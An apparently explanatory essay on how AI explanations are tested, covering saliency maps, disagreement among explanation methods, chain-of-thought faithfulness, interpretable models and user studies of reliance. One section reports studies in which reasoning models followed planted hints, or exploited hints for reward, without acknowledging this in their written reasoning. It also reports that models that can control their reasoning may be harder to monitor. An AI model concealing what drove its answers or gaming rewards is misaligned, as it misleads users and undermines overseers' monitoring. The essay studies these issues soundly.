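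Later work complicated this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the images. It used constructed pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the area the map should highlight was known. Guided backpropagation, which had done poorly in the original check, passed this one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the checks to models that locate objects.

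Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model. A map can pass and still not show how the model used the region it highlights. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. A user who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

### When explanations disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often found that the methods disagreed. It bothered them when methods differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, or the sign of an input's effect. One described a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.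 The data scientists ignored differences in the raw numbers, which nearly all of them considered impossible to compare.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six methods. One test used a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, with seven inputs such as age and number of prior crimes. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when the inputs were large regions, with a correlation of about 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model.

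Some disagreements between explanations are harmless. Gradients and Shapley values gave different numbers for f because they measure different things, and both were right. But practitioners have no agreed way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 researchers and engineers. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary habit, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. They picked SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements where it was an option.

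*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This spares users confusing conflicts between explanations and may also make the model simpler to explain. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model.

### The reasoning that language models write

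Most people now encounter AI explanations as text. A language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and newer "reasoning models" are trained to do this at length. Unlike a heat map, this text comes before the answer, so the model can use it to work out the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

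Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a different option, for example that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that such hints systematically shifted models' answers while the reasoning gave other grounds.

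Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in its 2025 study "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

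Those models are now old. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often, and the rate varied considerably with the kind of hint.

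| Hint given with the question | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

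The hints that appear least often in models' explanations are also the ones ordinary users are most likely to give. For example, a doctor who includes a suspected diagnosis in a question is giving a hint much like the professor's opinion.

The higher figures do not prove progress, since DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The standard alone can change the result a lot. For Young's main figures, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale words, put the overall rate at 82.6% and raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*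 (2026), Young compared three such procedures on the same cases and found that they sometimes barely agreed.

Users may not even see the reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the hint. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, people who read only the answer miss the hint.

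Tests on more recent commercial models also find gaps, though they measure something slightly different. *SpatialChain* (2026) uses questions about where things are in images. One judge model found the reasoning poorly grounded, with a faithfulness score of 0.5 or lower, for 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct answers and 25% of GPT-5.4's. With a stricter judge, the figures were 55% and 37%. Newer models can also control more of what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and the company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

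### When written reasoning is informative

Several researchers think that hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that people should treat the reasoning as a scratchpad. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to use a hint that a professor prefers option A, but it does need one for a clue that takes several steps to work out, so those steps should appear in the text.

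METR tested this with maths problems too hard for the models to solve, each given with a clue to the answer. One clue hid the answer in a software update, and to find it the model had to count the characters in a phrase and add 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could use only by writing something down, METR found just three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is relaxed because a model could meet it by working through a clue without admitting that it was one, as models often did. On the stricter standard of the earlier tests, the models remained unreliable even with hard clues.

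METR also had a second language model, the detector, read the reasoning and decide whether the first model had used a clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had been used and was right about 96.2% of those without one. That is strong evidence that the information is in the text. But METR had refined the detector's instructions on similar examples, the models dated from 2025, and a specially written prompt pushed them to use the clues. A customer reading a long chain of thought once is much less able than the detector to find this information.

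Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short account can include everything that influenced an answer. They tested small models whose reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. In one test, they made a model forget a reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the texts they could examine that omitted the hint contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. When they sampled the reasoning 16 times, one model mentioned the professor cited in the hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Extra samples made almost no difference when the hint was in hidden data or in a pattern of black squares.

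The distinction is fair, but it improves the models' reputation more than it helps users. A user normally reads one explanation, not sixteen. If that explanation leaves out what changed the answer, the user will predict the next answer wrongly, even if every sentence in it is true. Written reasoning is most useful for problems that must be worked out in steps, such as long calculations. It is least useful for spotting the simple influences that users might most want to know about, such as flattery or an authority's opinion.

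### Models built to be understood

If an explanation can't be both short and faithful, designers can change the model, as Rushby changed the autopilot's rules. Rudin argues that people should do this for all high-stakes decisions. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

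Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race can closely match the scores of a tool that doesn't use it. Rudin does not claim to know how COMPAS works, because it is secret, but she argues that ProPublica's formula cannot establish whether it depends on race.

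Her alternative is a model that people can read in full. One method, CORELS, searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, it produced a model with three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries for those factors, more than half of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

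Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She describes a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Readable models let the team find and correct faults in the data, which helped more than the choice of algorithm. Krishna and colleagues repeat the common view that complicated models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of meaningful facts, such as age and income. She grants that deep learning brought large gains on images, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models too.

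COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for Rudin because, as she notes, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that three rules can replace a long secret questionnaire, but not that rules can replace a model that reads X-rays, let alone one that writes software. Nobody has a list of rules that does either job as well. Readable models also take more expert time and computation to build, which Rudin considers justified where lives are at stake.

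People may not understand such models in practice. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which a supposedly interpretable model made people worse at noticing its mistakes. A model meant to show its own workings also needs checking. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show users which patches of a picture it relied on, and the classifier's designers ran Adebayo's scrambling test to check that its maps of those patches were genuine.

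### What researchers can see inside a model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model computes from its internal activity, without relying on what it writes. One of their simplest tools is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular piece of information in that activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did as well as a language model that read the entire reasoning afterwards, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. Other researchers are trying to turn internal computation into readable text, as in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026).

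So far, analysing a model's internals is mostly useful to the people who build and study models. Anthropic analysed the internals of Claude Mythos 5.1 to judge how far it could rely on its own safety tests, and customers can read the findings in the system card. They can't run the analysis on the answers they receive, because that would require access to the model's internals and the skill to interpret them. Users benefit indirectly when a developer finds a fault this way and corrects it before release.

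A probe could in principle drive a more useful indicator for users, such as a light that comes on when the user's suggestion has swayed the answer. Unlike the MD-11's "late descent" label, the light would sometimes be wrong, because a probe only estimates what the model is doing. The developer would also have to choose in advance which influences to look for, and a language model is subject to far more influences than the eight behaviours that were enough for the MD-11.

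## How explanations are tested with users

Researchers can check an explanation against the model without users, by scrambling the model or planting a hint. But a doctor may still misread an explanation that passes such a check, ignore it, or find it convincing when the diagnosis is wrong, and only tests with people can show whether this happens.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels. At the most demanding level, the intended users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations, and researchers measure whether their diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with those achieved using human-written explanations.

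At the middle level, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting a model's output or choosing the better of two explanations. The participants can be lay people, so these experiments are cheaper and can be larger.

Tests at the lowest level involve no people. They measure a formal property, such as the number of rules in a model, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Rudin's preferred method is designed to keep that number small. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

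Researchers can also automate the middle level. In *ALMANACS* (2023), a program replaces the participant and uses explained examples to predict a language model's answers to new yes/no questions. The test is easy to repeat for every new model, but a program may benefit from explanations that people can't follow.

### How many papers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the explainable AI papers that include any test with people. Working with a librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also used terms such as "user test" or "human evaluation". They read those 253 papers and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included a test of their method with people, which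 is 0.7% of the 18,254.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search missed papers that described their user studies only in the main text or in terms it didn't cover. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which had evaluated with users. They respond that even if their own figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7%. Their count is more informative about the 237 papers that mentioned human testing up front, 109 of which had not done any.

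The tests that did take place were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

### What people say and what they can do

Asking people for their opinion is the easiest way to evaluate an explanation. Other measures give them something to do.

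| Measure | What participants do | How a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate how much they like or trust the explanation | People may like a false explanation |
| Self-rated understanding | Rate how well they understand the system | They may be overconfident |
| Simulatability, given input | Predict the system's output for a case | They may know the right answer and nothing about the system |
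| Simulatability, altered input | Predict the output after a change to the case | They may not use this knowledge when making decisions |
| Error detection | Identify the system's wrong outputs | They may reject many right outputs too |
| Joint decision | Decide with the system's help | They may copy a system that is more accurate than they are |
| Appropriate reliance | Decide before and after seeing the system's output | Having to answer first may make them more careful |

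In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) tested a program that answers questions about diabetes predictions by running methods such as SHAP and having a language model write up the results. Twenty university students and researchers who work with AI each rated 15 of its explanations. The researchers report that over 90% responded positively on trust and curiosity, but they counted neutral answers as positive. The highest figure in their table, 93%, is for the statement "I want to know more about what the AI did," which people might agree with because the explanation had not told them enough. Only 33% were confident in the system, and the same share liked using it for decisions.

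No participant had to predict an output or make a decision, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped. The ratings also can't show whether the explanations were accurate. When Chari and colleagues ran an automatic check on 170 of the written explanations, they scored only 25% for how well the underlying results supported the text. A participant who saw only a question and its explanation would have had little chance of noticing this lack of support.

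People's reports of their own behaviour are also only a rough guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

### How to build a simulatability test

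A simulatability test measures how well people can predict a system's output after seeing explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed one to isolate what the explanations themselves contribute. Their models are now very old, but the design remains a useful template. One model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and another judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The test of predictions for new inputs had four steps:

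1. Participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

The improvement from step 2 to step 4 measured how much the explanations helped. In the test with altered inputs, participants saw a case, the right answer, the model's output and a changed version of the case, then predicted the model's output for the changed version. They repeated the task with an explanation of the original output.

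Hase and Bansal tested people on different cases from the ones explained to them, because an explanation often gives away the output it explains. They also chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Models are usually right, so otherwise a participant who knew nothing about the model could have predicted its outputs well by giving the right answer each time. Participants had to answer every question, because letting them skip some would have given an unfair advantage to a method that explained only a few cases well.

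Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with 32 trained undergraduates, who gave more than 2,100 answers. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% without explanations. A method that compares each case with a similar known example added about 10 points in the tests with altered inputs, from an average of 63% without explanations. No other gain was statistically significant. These two gains are tentative, because the study made 20 comparisons, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance. Practice may also account for part of the improvement, because participants studied the same cases twice and no group did so without explanations.

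An explanation can be accurate and still not help, as one of the film reviews shows. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method gave only the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not indicate that the output would become negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change with the various methods' explanations in front of them.

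Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the system's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. A combination of four methods was among the best rated but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

### Freezing the simulator

Participants in Hase and Bansal's test only had to predict the model's behavior. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s, tests pilots' predictions while they are busy flying a simulator. The simulator freezes at moments the pilots can't anticipate, and the displays go blank. The pilots answer questions about what the aircraft is doing, what this means for the flight and what will happen next. The flight then resumes, and the researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record.

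The MD-11 experiment left the displays on during questioning, so pilots could read some of the answers off the screen. Blanking the displays prevents this, but pilots may then fail a question about a number they would normally look up.

Freezing the simulator interrupts the flight, and after the first freeze the pilots expect more questions and may watch the automation more closely than usual. The technique would also suit AI agents, since a researcher could pause an agent before its next step and ask the user what that step will be. It suits a model that reads X-rays less well, because each image is a separate case.

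### Predicting a system and deciding with it

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to real decisions. They showed people photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four meals it treated as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could reveal an error, such as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

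In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers and both kinds of explanation, one kind after the other.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
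| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People judging the meals preferred the list of ingredients, but they overcame the AI's errors more often when they saw similar meals. A designer who followed their preference would have picked the less useful explanation, and one who measured how accurately people predicted the AI's answers would have found no difference. The people making those predictions preferred similar meals, the opposite of the people who had to decide, so their preference is not a reliable way to choose an explanation.

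Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it when making a decision. People in the prediction task found the list of ingredients more mentally demanding, so those judging the meals may have accepted the AI's answer without making the effort to check the list. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while judging meals, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Talking through their decisions probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a common method in user studies, changes the behaviour that researchers are trying to observe.

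The two online experiments also differed in other ways. The people predicting the AI's answers were told the true fat content and earned $2 for about seven minutes, while those in the other experiment earned $5 for about ten minutes. The main results held when Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments, but repeating them with nearly the same set-up would not remove these differences.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

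Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that final answers are not enough to measure it. If a doctor and an AI both diagnose pneumonia, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or would have reached the same diagnosis alone. Participants in their design therefore answer once, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the others. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out, they are:

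relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose a doctor checks 100 X-rays for pneumonia, answering yes or no each time. The doctor's first answer and the AI's are both right on 50 X-rays and both wrong on 10. Only the doctor is right on 20, and only the AI is right on the remaining 20. The doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

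| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor first wrong, AI right: doctor switches | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Doctor first right, AI wrong: doctor keeps the answer | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Correct final answers | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 14 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

A study that measured only accuracy would show no effect from the explanations, but in this example they made the doctor accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. As a result, six more patients got the correct diagnosis, and six others got a wrong one that the doctor would otherwise have avoided. If missing a case of pneumonia is worse than treating a healthy patient, the benefit and the harm may not be equal.

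Real explanations can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even if users get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, users can raise the score by accepting more of its advice in general. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

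Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten judged reliance from final answers, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured how far the technology dominated people's decisions, for better or worse. "Overreliance" can also refer to different quantities. Raees and Papangelis's formula counts the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, as a share of all initial disagreements. For the doctor with explanations, this is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Counting every wrong AI answer that the doctor accepted gives 20 out of 30, or 67%.

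Twenty of the 22 studies had people answer before seeing the AI's advice, at least in some experiments. This lets researchers calculate the two ratios, but it may make people less likely to accept bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision. Many real systems show their output immediately, so their users may rely on it more than participants in these studies did.

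Judging reliance case by case also has a more basic problem. Suppose an AI is more accurate than its user, but its errors look random, as they did to some of the workers on Bansal and colleagues' simulated production line. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the user should then accept every answer, yet doing so would give the user a relative self-reliance of zero, which looks like complete failure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) deals with this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It distinguishes between losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and losses caused by people's inability to tell the cases apart.

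### Why studies are hard to compare

Many experiments recruit people on crowdsourcing platforms, where money is the main reason to take part. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies, published up to November 2023. Of the 88 that described how they paid people, 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus. With flat pay, the quickest way to earn the money is to accept whatever the AI suggests, so overreliance in these studies may have more to do with the pay than with the explanations. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to check, though it is a poor substitute for a clinician's responsibility for a patient. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. Kaur and colleagues recommend designing incentives around each study's aims and publishing the reasoning.

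The people and systems in these experiments also differ from those in real use. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers decide when the AI will be wrong. But they usually have to create the explanations too, and a study with invented explanations can't show what happens when a real explanation method misdescribes a real model.

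When an AI is much more accurate than the participants, they may do better with its help just by accepting its answers. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people without the AI judged 46% of the meals correctly, slightly worse than chance. They reached 68% with the AI's answers and 74% when explanations were added. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. The gain from explanations therefore doesn't show that people judged the advice better, which is why the separate results for the meals the AI got wrong matter.

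These figures also show why control groups are important. The explanations added 6 percentage points to what the AI's answers achieved alone. Without the group that received answers but no explanations, Buçinca and colleagues could have compared explained advice only with no AI at all, and the difference would have been 28 points.

Small samples can misrepresent users or hide real effects. In a simulatability test for *InterroLang* (2023), four of the six participants had co-written the paper, so they were hardly representative of ordinary users. Hase and Bansal collected many more answers, but their estimates typically had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so an explanation that improved predictions by five points could easily have appeared to do nothing.

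*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found many contradictory results in the field. In some studies, counterfactual explanations increased trust, while in another they only added mental work. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the contradictions to poorly described tasks, experiments without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. They note that experts depend less on explanations of individual outputs because they can often decide from the raw data. For example, a doctor who can read an X-ray may ignore an explanation that would influence a crowd worker.

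## What explanations do to people's decisions

Developers add explanations to AI systems hoping that people will accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. In experiments with apartment prices, loan requests, medical cases and trivia questions, explanations have often led people to accept more of both or made no difference. Several problems cause this, and solving one may not solve another.

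### A visible formula and an odd apartment

The most complete explanation of a model is the model itself, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when people can see all of it in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the price it predicted. In most of the experiments, the researchers also compared this two-factor formula with an eight-factor one that gave practically the same predictions.

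People who saw the two-factor formula were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-factor version. Participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the formula.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million and the predicted price was much too high. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to notice this, but they usually corrected the price less than people who could not see it.

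| Participants | What changed between experiments | Did people who saw the formula correct its mistake less? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Original version, with New York prices | Yes |
| 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model | No difference |
| 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

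The original result may be partly due to the experiment's design. Participants had to guess the model's output before giving their own price. Those who could not see the formula assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed low, which may have pulled their own estimates in the right direction. But people who saw the formula still did worse in the last experiment, which left out the guessing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted them from the apartment.

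Unlike the autopilot displays, which often left out what the pilot needed, this screen showed everything participants needed. A line of red text about the odd layout helped them more than the formula did. But the warning worked because the researchers already knew what was wrong. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, which would help only with the kinds it could detect. The participants were also lay people paid a flat amount.

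### Explanations as reasons to agree

In many early studies, as in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised, so they could improve their accuracy just by accepting its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies. In one, people working alone correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake. With an AI's answers and explanations they reached 75%, but the AI alone scored 87%.

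Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Most saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and some of these also got an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they could not expect to earn it by copying the AI.

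On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Both assisted groups did better than the AI alone, but the explanations did not improve accuracy further. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, seeing reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

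The book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so they may have noticed the mistakes and learned to ignore the AI.

The models in this study are now old, but the law questions are still relevant. One of the researchers wrote the arguments, including a plausible case for each wrong answer, much like the text a language model generates to justify a mistake. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the runner-up answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

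Clinicians have the same difficulty. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they diagnosed 73% correctly. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps of the chest X-ray. A model that the researchers deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps could have alerted clinicians that this model was relying on the wrong things, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when they were shown. The small improvement over the biased model without heat maps could have been chance.

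More recent evidence from health decisions is similar, though the participants were not clinicians. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) asked 108 people questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes, and bad advice changed their answers about as often as good advice did. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). The study also compared six aids, including written explanations and confidence levels, but its abstract and results section are inconsistent on whether the written explanations improved accuracy.

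### The feeling of understanding

People may stop examining a system because they think they already understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described a general tendency to overestimate one's understanding of how things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) recounts their procedure. People rated how well they understood devices such as zippers and can openers, then wrote step-by-step accounts of how a few of them worked. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards they rated their understanding about half a standard deviation lower. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

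In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI model that estimated whether borrowers would default. Participants explored a table of loan requests in which colours showed the Shapley value of each fact about the borrower. They then described how the model worked, predicted its output in eight test questions, and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

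| Stage | 107 people online | 40 people with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, people answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have given them nearly two. Taking the test did not make them less confident, so they apparently couldn't tell how badly they were doing. The online group became much less confident only after seeing the right answers, and ended up less confident than when they started. Describing the model in writing clearly affected only the supervised group, who also spent longer on it. A training course that asks users to explain a system back to the instructor may therefore fail to reveal misunderstandings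 that a marked test would.

Everyone who took Chromik and colleagues' test had seen explanations, so the study can't show whether the Shapley values helped at all. A newer experiment more cleanly separates how predictable people find a program from how well they can predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that when random errors were added to explanations of a program that judged the sentiment of sentences, people became significantly worse at predicting the program but rated it just as predictable as before. The suggested reason is that people mistook their own opinion of each sentence for knowledge of the program.

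In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people who saw text written by a language model alongside a visual explanation reported understanding the AI better and trusting it more, and the two increases were linked. Perceived understanding is a poor basis for trust if it can stay high while people's predictions get worse.

### What checking costs

Many people also do not take the time to read explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

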